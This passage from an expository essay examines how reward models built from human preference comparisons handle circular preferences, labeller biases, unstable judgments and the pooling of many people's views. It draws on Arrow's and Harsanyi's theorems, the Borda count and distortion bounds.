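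According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), circular preferences in the data typically come from near ties, questions with several good answers, and disagreement among labellers. Its developers kept the single score and put extra labelling effort into comparisons that were hard for their model to order.

### Comparing answers without scores

Others have replaced the score with a formula that takes both answers at once. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes the General Preference Model, which gives each answer a list of numbers. In the model's simplest form, we can picture the answers as points on a clock face, where each answer beats any other less than half a turn clockwise from it. If A, B and C are at twelve, four and eight o'clock, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If the log odds of winning are the sine of the angle between the two answers, the winner in each of these pairs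 is preferred 70% of the time. With longer lists, the model can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences.

The idea is older than language models. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to a generalisation of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory. This generalisation assigns numbers to pairs of options, so it can represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

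Without scores, training needs a different goal. One proposal, Nash learning, is to look for a way of answering that no other would beat more than half the time. In the clock example, a model that always wrote A would lose 70% of comparisons to one that always wrote C. A model that wrote each answer a third of the time would win half its comparisons against any rival.

Some answers may also form a circle while another answer is better than all of them. Huang and colleagues prove that the General Preference Model, with lists of any fixed length, cannot represent every such case. They therefore combine an ordinary score for the overall ranking with a cyclic part for the rest. The combined model did better than either part alone on a standard benchmark, but the gain they highlight is only 1.23%. This fits the evidence from Chatbot Arena, where the cyclic part is real but small.

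### What the judge notices

Thurstone's Case V and the Bradley–Terry formula both assume that judgments are equally noisy for every pair. This is how scores can go wrong in the three-answer example. Xing supposes that the log odds of a choice equal

default + attention × true difference,

where the true difference is how the labeller would judge after considering everything relevant. The default covers whatever draws her to one answer before she has weighed its merits, such as its position on the screen.

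Suppose A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 to her on full reflection. B and C might be almost identical except for one wrong date, which stands out when she sees them side by side, so her attention to the difference is 2. If A has a different structure, she may find it harder to compare with the others. Attention of 0.4 for A against B and 0.2 for A against C, with no defaults, gives exactly the choices in the table. In every pair, she chooses the better answer more often than not, but the reward model ranks the answers wrongly because it treats the most noticeable difference as the largest.

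More comparisons can't solve this by themselves, because different explanations can fit the same choices. Log odds of 1 could come from a true difference of 1 with attention of 1, from a difference of 10 with attention of 0.1, or from no difference and a default of 1. Even if a developer knows how attentive labellers are, she needs about four times as many comparisons to find out which answer is better if their attention is halved.

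Length is the best-studied feature that may sway labellers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which covers several languages, found the strongest preference for longer answers in Hindi, where people chose the longer answer as more relevant 85.6% of the time. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the language, the question and the material.

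A preference for a longer answer can be reasonable, because the extra words may be useful. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier work in which two corrections for length made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on requests where people wanted the longer answer. To tell a bias from a reasonable preference, someone has to judge what the extra words contribute.

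Wording can also affect a person's judgments, as Kahneman and Tversky showed with gambles. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines people's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful requests to an AI system were. When the same person rated two requests with the same meaning but different wording, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrased version. The paper also reports a broader inconsistency rate of 35.66% for this dataset, but that figure overstates the problem because it includes pairs in which one request really was more harmful.

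The order of the answers measurably affects AI judges. *PRIMEAPE* had them compare answers in both orders. On overall quality, they chose whichever answer came first, even after the order was swapped, in 16.4% of cases and whichever came second in 5.4%. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a comparison website run by the French government, warns that human voters may also respond to emojis, an answer's opening words or how fast it appears, but gives no rates.

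### Disagreement as a measure of strength

Thurstone inferred how far apart two crimes were from how often his students disagreed about them, and a reward model treats labellers' disagreements the same way. But people can agree almost unanimously about something that hardly matters, such as whether to take £10 or £9.99. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Both corrections produce a large gap in score, although the second matters far more.

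They also prove that no method can always find the best language model from rankings alone. The proof needs only two requests and two language models, one better at answering the first request and the other better at answering the second. Two developers could agree about both comparisons but disagree about which request is more important. Their data would be identical, so any method would choose the same model for both, and one of them would get the model she likes less.

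The proof does not rule out learning something from how often people choose each answer. Whitfill and Slocum reply that most datasets contain only one judgment per pair. A network can partly make up for that by learning from similar pairs. Even then, it learns how reliably people choose the correct advice, not how much they would mind getting the wrong advice.

Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Bentham had proposed much the same test for pleasures, though Whitfill and Slocum took theirs from experimental economics. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 judgments, and reported that naming a price took only 6–10% longer than just choosing the better answer. No money changed hands, so the amounts may not match what the labellers would really have paid.

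In one experiment, labellers compared two language models that differed on only three requests. They judged each pair of answers, named their payments, and then said which model they preferred overall. A version of DPO fitted to the payments matched this overall preference in 90.27% of 401 trials, against 83.29% for standard DPO, which uses only the ordinary comparisons. The two methods gave different results in 48 trials, and the version fitted to the payments was right in 91.67% of those.

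The advantage was smaller after full training. The two methods favoured the better answer about equally often, 51.6% of the time with payments and 51.1% without. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each case by the payment, the figures were 56.7% with payments and 52.8% without. The new method did worse on questions of style. As intended, it gave up unimportant improvements to gain important ones.

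Whitfill and Slocum also make a weaker argument against the Bradley–Terry formula, that the payments do not follow the bell-like curve it uses. That curve describes the noise in judging a single pair, and the formula does not predict how many pairs in a dataset are far apart and how many are close.

An even split is also ambiguous. It may mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is much better in a way labellers miss. Xing suggests using response times to help tell these cases apart. In an earlier experiment, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference, but people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was greatest. The same difference also affected some participants' choices up to six times as strongly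 as others'. Comparing essays is much harder than comparing bars, and labellers may choose quickly only because they haven't read the essays.

Another method changes the loss instead of asking people how much better an answer is. In 2024 Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues published KTO, named after Kahneman and Tversky. Labellers mark single answers as good or bad, without recording how good or bad they are. The loss scores each answer relative to a reference point, using a curve shaped like the one in prospect theory. Developers can give bad answers more weight than good ones. But the evidence for that curve came from choices between gambles, not between written answers.

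### Whether preferences last

Samuelson's consistency test assumed that a shopper's tastes stayed the same from week to week. A developer makes a similar assumption when she fits a reward model to old comparisons and uses it to train new systems.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked ten participants to repeat 75 comparisons after three days, without showing them their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Thurstone's assumption predicts this difference, since stronger preferences should be more stable, but with so few comparisons it could easily be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the other 32% may be ties rather than reversals.

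Most people's tastes change little in three days, so these results probably show that the judgments were unsteady. In Ghafouri and colleagues' study, one person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the dataset that contains this example, people's ratings of near-identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 19.91% of pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues think that some people have no opinion about such exchanges and answer only because someone has asked. If so, the reward model has no preference to learn, however carefully the developer handles the noise.

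They also found that the less consistent half of the raters in their other dataset gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average. Removing inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. They conclude that inconsistency is not just random error that averages out. The scale may explain part of this pattern, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

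One remedy is to show labellers some pairs twice, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes. A person who answers at random will agree with herself half the time, so a higher rate is some evidence that she has a view. Developers could then discard unstable judgments or give them less weight, although Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unclear whether this produces better reward models. Repeats cannot detect a labeller who makes the same mistake every time. Few datasets include repeated pairs, so it is hard to say how much people's preferences about answers change over months or years.

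### The reward model as a proxy

A developer may reply that she needs scores that help her train a better system, and never meant the reward model as a theory of how people judge. Ramsey defended his psychology in the same way by comparing it to Newton's mechanics. Labellers did clearly prefer InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's.

There is a strong case that single scores lose little by ignoring circular preferences. The best single scores for the Arena votes lose only 0.0034 bits per comparison, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss, and part of that loss is sampling noise. In the three-answer example, where the scores reverse the ranking, the loss is about 0.06 bits, more than 15 times as much. However, the Arena scores are for whole language models, and averaging over many requests may hide larger mismatches between individual answers. Ghafouri and colleagues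 accept that many comparisons involve clear differences in quality, which people probably judge consistently, and that it is reasonable to treat an answer someone chooses 75% of the time as one she weakly prefers.

Defenders can also improve the noise model, for example by estimating how reliable each labeller is. Ghafouri and colleagues agree, but argue that a labeller with no opinion needs different treatment from one whose opinion depends on the wording.

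The defence is weaker for what labellers notice, because training amplifies small biases. Suppose labellers choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 51% of the time. A reward model that learns this exactly will be almost perfectly accurate about those pairs. But with β at 0.02, as in InstructGPT, the best policy would write the longer answer about seven times as often as the shorter, if both started out equally likely and nothing else restrained it. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that real training greatly amplifies a slight preference for length.

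Testing the reward model on new comparisons from the same labellers would not reveal such a problem, because the model would correctly predict their mistakes. Someone has to check the answers in another way. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) examined the 100 verdicts in an Anthropic dataset that seemed most affected by length. Four people, two of whom had co-written the paper, reread the answers without knowing which one the original labeller had chosen. The chosen answers often contained factual errors, and the rejected answers were more accurate.

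## What a reward model assumes when it pools many people's judgments

When labellers disagree, the developer needs a rule for combining their choices. Developers usually don't choose one deliberately, but fitting a single reward model to everybody's comparisons works as a voting rule. Kenneth Arrow's theorem on combining rankings and John Harsanyi's on combining utilities, both from the 1950s, apply to such rules.

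### Arrow's theorem

A natural rule is to let the majority decide between each pair of answers. Three people might rank three answers as follows.

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Carla | C | A | B |

Anna and Carla prefer A to B, Anna and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Carla prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is transitive, but the majority preferences of the three form a cycle, so no scores for A, B and C can represent them.

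In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), Arrow proved that other rules have problems too. He considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group, and set five conditions:

1. The rule works whatever rankings people have.
2. The group's ranking is complete and transitive.
3. If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
4. The group's preference between A and B depends only on how each person ranks those two, not on where anyone places C.
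5. There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences the group always follows.

No rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options meets all five of Arrow's conditions. Majority voting fails transitivity, since a majority can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) draws the usual lesson that, to avoid giving one person or a small group all the power, a rule has to relax the condition that the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

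A reward model always ranks answers completely and transitively, and no single labeller dictates the ranking. By Arrow's theorem, it must therefore sometimes violate unanimity or independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it can violate both. Unanimity requires the model to rank one answer above another whenever every labeller does. Independence requires its ranking of two answers to depend only on how the labellers rank those two.

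It is less clear how often majorities form circles. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that a circle becomes almost certain as the number of labellers grows. This can't be true for every number of answers, because with three answers and every ranking equally likely, fewer than 9% of large groups have a circle. The chance rises with the number of answers. But real opinions are less varied than random rankings, and circles made little difference in the votes from Chatbot Arena.

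### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi started from utilities instead of rankings. He assumed that each person's preferences between gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and that the group's preferences do too. He also assumed that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

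*W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c*.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with two people. Set the zero points so that some option *o* has a utility of 0 for Anna, for Ben and for the group. Let option *x* be worth *a* to Anna and *b* to Ben, option *y* be worth *a* to Anna and nothing to Ben, and option *z* be worth nothing to Anna and *b* to Ben. An even chance of *x* or *o* is worth *a*/2 to Anna and *b*/2 to Ben, and so is an even chance of *y* or *z*. Both people are indifferent between these gambles, so the group must be too:

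*½W(x) + ½·0 = ½W(y) + ½W(z)*, and so *W(x) = W(y) + W(z)*.

The group's utility is therefore a part that depends on Anna plus a part that depends on Ben. Gambles between *y* and *o* show that multiplying Anna's utility by any fraction multiplies her part by the same fraction, so each part must be a constant times that person's utility.

The theorem gives a reason for adding utilities, which Bentham never had, but it doesn't determine each person's weight. If we multiply Anna's utilities by ten and divide her weight by ten, the group's ranking stays the same, so we can't use the theorem to tell whether Anna gains more than Ben loses. A weight could even be zero or negative, unless we also assume that the group prefers any option that is better for someone and worse for nobody.

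Harsanyi thought people compare utilities all the time. Binmore reports that Harsanyi's favourite example was someone who can't use an expensive opera ticket and has to decide which of two friends would enjoy it more. In Binmore's account, an ideal observer makes such judgments for the whole society, and the weights record how she rescales each person's utilities to make them comparable. Another observer might choose different weights, and Robbins would have asked how anyone could show which observer was right.

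Peter Diamond objected to the assumption about the group's preferences. If both friends want the ticket equally and have equal weights, Harsanyi's group is indifferent between giving it to Anna and tossing a coin for it, though many people would think the coin toss fairer.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark questioned whether Harsanyi's theorem supports utilitarianism, because the utilities it adds come from choices between gambles and may not measure how well off people are. For example, if two people's utilities are the square roots of their well-being and the weights are equal, the outcome with the highest total utility may not have the highest total well-being.

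| Option | Anna's well-being | Ben's well-being | Total well-being | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 | 98 | 7 + 7 = 14 |
| 2 | 100 | 9 | 109 | 10 + 3 = 13 |

Harsanyi's formula favours the first option, although the second has more total well-being. The theorem proves only that the group's ranking can be written as a sum of certain numbers. Binmore replies that Bentham would probably have accepted the modern definition of utility. He may be right, but using that definition changes what the formula adds up. A stronger reply is that nobody has a separate measure of well-being to put in the middle columns.

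### Sixty mild preferences and forty strong ones

Labellers' choices between pairs of answers contain less information than either kind of utility. If 60 labellers out of 100 prefer answer A and 40 prefer answer B, the Bradley–Terry formula puts A ahead by

ln(60/40) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41.

Suppose the 60 people who prefer A would gain only 1 each from it, while the 40 who prefer B would gain 5 each. The total gain is 60 from A and 200 from B. The reward model still scores A higher, and training with a small β can make the language model almost certain to write A, even though the difference in score is small.

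These totals assume that both groups' gains are in the same unit. If the 40 would gain only 1 each, A would be better, but the labels would be the same. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

"Distributional Preference Learning" gives the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If the company trains on everyone's feedback, the chatbot will mention the grant less often. This saves most customers a little reading, but a poorer student may never learn how to pay for college.

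If labellers make mistakes in the way the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, the strength of their preferences has some effect on the pooled result. Suppose 60 labellers each gain 1 from A and 40 each gain 5 from B. The 60 choose A 73% of the time and the 40 choose B more than 99% of the time, so A gets only 44% of the choices and B wins. But the effect soon reaches a limit. If the 40 gained 50 each instead of 5, A's share would barely change, because they already choose B almost every time.

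### The Borda count

With more than two answers, the pooled scores follow a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. Each voter ranks the options and gives each one a point for every option ranked below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers in the same order as their total points under this rule, provided labellers compare every pair equally often and the model can give each answer any score. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the underlying equation to Zermelo's 1929 work on chess.

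The best-fitting scores reproduce each answer's actual number of wins, so a higher score means more wins. If every labeller compares every pair in line with her ranking, each Borda point is a win, so the scores rank the answers in the same order as the Borda count.

Now add a third answer, C, to the 60 and 40 labellers' choice. Nobody changes their mind about A and B.

| Labellers | Best | Middle | Worst |
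|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A | B | C |
| 40 | B | C | A |

A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40. The Bradley–Terry model now scores B about 0.31 higher than A and predicts that 58% of labellers prefer B to A, although 60% actually prefer A. Adding C reversed the order of A and B, which violates Arrow's fourth condition.

In effect, the Borda count measures how strongly someone prefers one answer to another by the number of steps between them in that person's ranking. The 60 people place A one step above B, and the 40 place B two steps above A, so B wins by 80 steps to 60. If the 40 do care more, this is an improvement, but the number of steps depends on which answers the developer included.

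That number can be arbitrary, because a language model often writes several versions of the same answer. If the groups had been 70 and 30, A would have won with 140 points against B's 130. Adding a paraphrase of C that labellers like as much as C would then make B the winner, with 230 points against A's 210. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and others that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates. If C and its paraphrase count half each, A wins again by 140 to 130. The developer still has to decide which answers are similar enough to count as near-duplicates.

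Labellers can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 had placed C above B, A would have won with 120 points, against 100 for C and 80 for B. This matters more when customers give feedback on a controversial topic than when labellers are contractors who don't know how others voted and don't care which answer wins.

Developers can change the voting rule, sometimes without meaning to. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects ask several people about each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. The reward model then ranks answers by how many of these majority votes they win, so A comes first in the table above. A bare majority now counts as much as a unanimous vote. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents loss functions that correspond to different voting rules, so that developers can choose a rule openly. They still have to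 decide which rule is best, and Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options and three well-known methods pick three different winners.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

Under the Borda count, an answer that everyone prefers to another always scores higher. A real reward model can violate even this condition, Arrow's third, because the same parameters determine the scores of all answers. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves this for reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features, with fitted weights. The following example uses the numbers from the proof and adds labels for the features.

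| Answer | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Sixty labellers add the two ratings together, so they rank the answers A, B, C. Forty care only about keeping the answer short on detail, so they rank them C, B, A. B wins half its comparisons, and the best-fitting scores place it exactly halfway between A and C. If the model gives *p* points for each unit of detail and *q* for each unit of warmth, then

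*p + q = ½(2p + q)*, and so *q = 0*.

The model therefore gives warmth no weight, and the vote totals make *p* about 0.27. A fourth answer, D, has slightly less detail than C (−0.1) and slightly more warmth (0.2). The 60 prefer D to C because its ratings add up to 0.1, and the 40 prefer it because it has less detail. The reward model nevertheless scores D lower than C. In the proof, the training data include the unanimous comparison itself, along with other near-copies that barely change the fit.

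Developers usually train the whole network, not just a set of weights on fixed features. But Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that the same failure can occur with more flexible models, including simple neural networks of any fixed width. They also show that a weighted sum of features respects unanimous preferences if the differences between the options compared in training are equally large and spread evenly across all directions. This case is idealised, but it suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing comparisons carefully.

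Ge and colleagues propose a different rule, which ranks answers that win many majority contests as high as possible without reversing any unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm that violates unanimous and majority preferences less often than the Bradley–Terry method. The impossibility proofs show that failures can occur, but not that they are common. Large groups of labellers are rarely unanimous, but Hollender and Kraiczy think the unanimity condition matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, and an AI system compares answers according to each.

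### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much pooling judgments could reduce users' average utility. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average utility they could have had.

They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a person chooses *x* over *y* with probability σ(*k*(*u(x) − u(y)*)). A higher *k* means more consistent choices. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

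(*k*/2) × (1 + e^(−*k*)) / (1 − e^(−*k*)),

which is about 2.5 when *k* is 5.

To see where this limit comes from, suppose that 20 people in 100 get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from any other answer. The other 80 get 0 from A and 0.1 from each of the others. When *k* is 5, the 20 choose A over another answer 99% of the time, and the 80 do so 38% of the time, so A wins half its comparisons, just like every other answer. A's average utility is 0.2, against 0.08 for the others, but the comparisons don't show this difference. A method that has to pick from many such answers will probably not choose A.

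RLHF can do worse than this limit. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, its distortion is at most the square of the limit, or about 6.4 when *k* is 5. If the trained model has to stay close to the starting model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with *k*. Nash learning, which doesn't use scores, meets the limit exactly in both cases. But it doesn't protect every minority. If 60 people always choose A and 40 always choose B, Nash learning without a penalty also produces A every time.

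Distortion is a worst case, so these figures don't show what a typical user loses. The calculation also assumes the same *k* for everyone so that preferences can be compared across people. A person who chooses more consistently therefore counts as having stronger preferences, though she may only be better at telling answers apart. Edgeworth's unit of pleasure had the same weakness.

### When pooling works

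The case for pooling is strongest when labellers disagree because some of them are wrong. If each of 101 people has a 60% chance of picking the correct answer from two, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. In that case, a developer should treat the minority's votes as noise.

Pooling can also work when people really want different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, except for some unusual distributions, the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Differences in taste might roughly satisfy this condition. The Pell Grant example doesn't, because only one of the answers matters enormously to a particular group.

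Ignoring how strongly people feel can also be an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and pooling limits how much influence a fanatic can have. The Borda count also tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. That seems right for a public information service, but it may make creative writing bland.

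All these arguments depend on why people disagree, and a 60–40 split doesn't show whether the minority are mistaken, have different tastes or stand to lose something important.

### Who the labellers are

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person should get, but a developer who pools comparisons has to weight people somehow, even if she never thinks about it. The total loss has one term for each comparison, so unless she adjusts it, someone who makes 1,000 comparisons counts ten times as much as someone who makes 100. People who make none have no direct influence, even if they use the system every day.

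Conitzer and colleagues list where earlier projects found their labellers, including the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The developers of InstructGPT screened contractors partly for agreement with the researchers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that a model trained on the judgments of an unrepresentative group of contractors does not optimise society's preferences.

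The data may not record the labellers' own preferences, since labellers work from detailed instructions. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that people outside the company normally don't see these instructions, so they can't check whether the finished model follows them.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing labellers who represent the people the system will affect, as some governments do for citizens' assemblies, or letting those people elect representatives. Developers could also reweight the labels they have. Suppose 80% of the college chatbot's labellers have high incomes, but only half of the students it is meant to serve do. Counting each low-income labeller four times would give the two groups equal influence. This corrects for the mix of labellers, but not for how much more the grant matters to one group. Developers could also give experienced labellers extra weight, though this would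 abandon the democratic principle that all votes count equally.

### Keeping people's preferences apart

Conitzer and colleagues mainly propose making the combining rule an explicit step. In one version, several people rank the same answers, and the developer combines their rankings with a chosen voting rule before training. In another, the developer trains a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer, predicts ratings for a representative sample of the population, and combines those. The developer can then change the rule or its weights without collecting new labels. However, the predictions may be poor for groups that supplied few labels, and averaging the ratings still assumes that one person's 7 means the same as another's.

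*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) limits the choice of rule further. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so the best policy should not depend on where each person's zero is set. The paper shows that only a weighted sum, plus a constant, guarantees this. If people's scores were multiplied, for example, an answer that scores 2 for both Anna and Ben would beat one that scores 3 for Anna and 1 for Ben, by 4 to 3. Adding 10 to all Ben's scores would reverse the result, to 24 against 33, although his preferences are the same. As in Harsanyi's theorem, the weights still have to be chosen.

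Collecting more comparisons from each person would also help. A group's choices may split evenly between two answers because everyone is indifferent or because two camps strongly disagree. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person isn't enough to distinguish these cases, but that two can be enough to reveal the mix of preferences in the group under certain assumptions.

Siththaranjan and colleagues kept one model but had it predict a range of scores for each answer. They tested this on Anthropic data in which some labellers had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They used the reward models to score pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of cases, compared with 52% for one trained only on the helpfulness labels and 4%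 for one trained only on the harmlessness labels. With training on all the data, judging each answer by the low end of its predicted range reduced the rate to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68% to 66%. They did not test chatbots trained on these scores.

A developer can also train a separate reward model for each group of people with similar preferences. Users might then see several answers or choose a model themselves. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group that splits up to eat at two restaurants because a minority hates the majority's choice. They add that separate systems could divide people unnecessarily or come into conflict, and that a national government may need a single system for everyone.

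Personalised reward models estimate each user's own preferences. No single user makes enough comparisons to train a whole network, so these methods typically describe each user as a mixture of a few common patterns and estimate that mixture from a handful of choices. Halpern and colleagues warn that such a system may reinforce what users already believe. Personalisation also doesn't help when an answer affects someone else. If a man asks for help forging his neighbour's signature, a model of his preferences may give a high score to an answer that helps him, and the developer still has to decide how much the neighbour's interests count.
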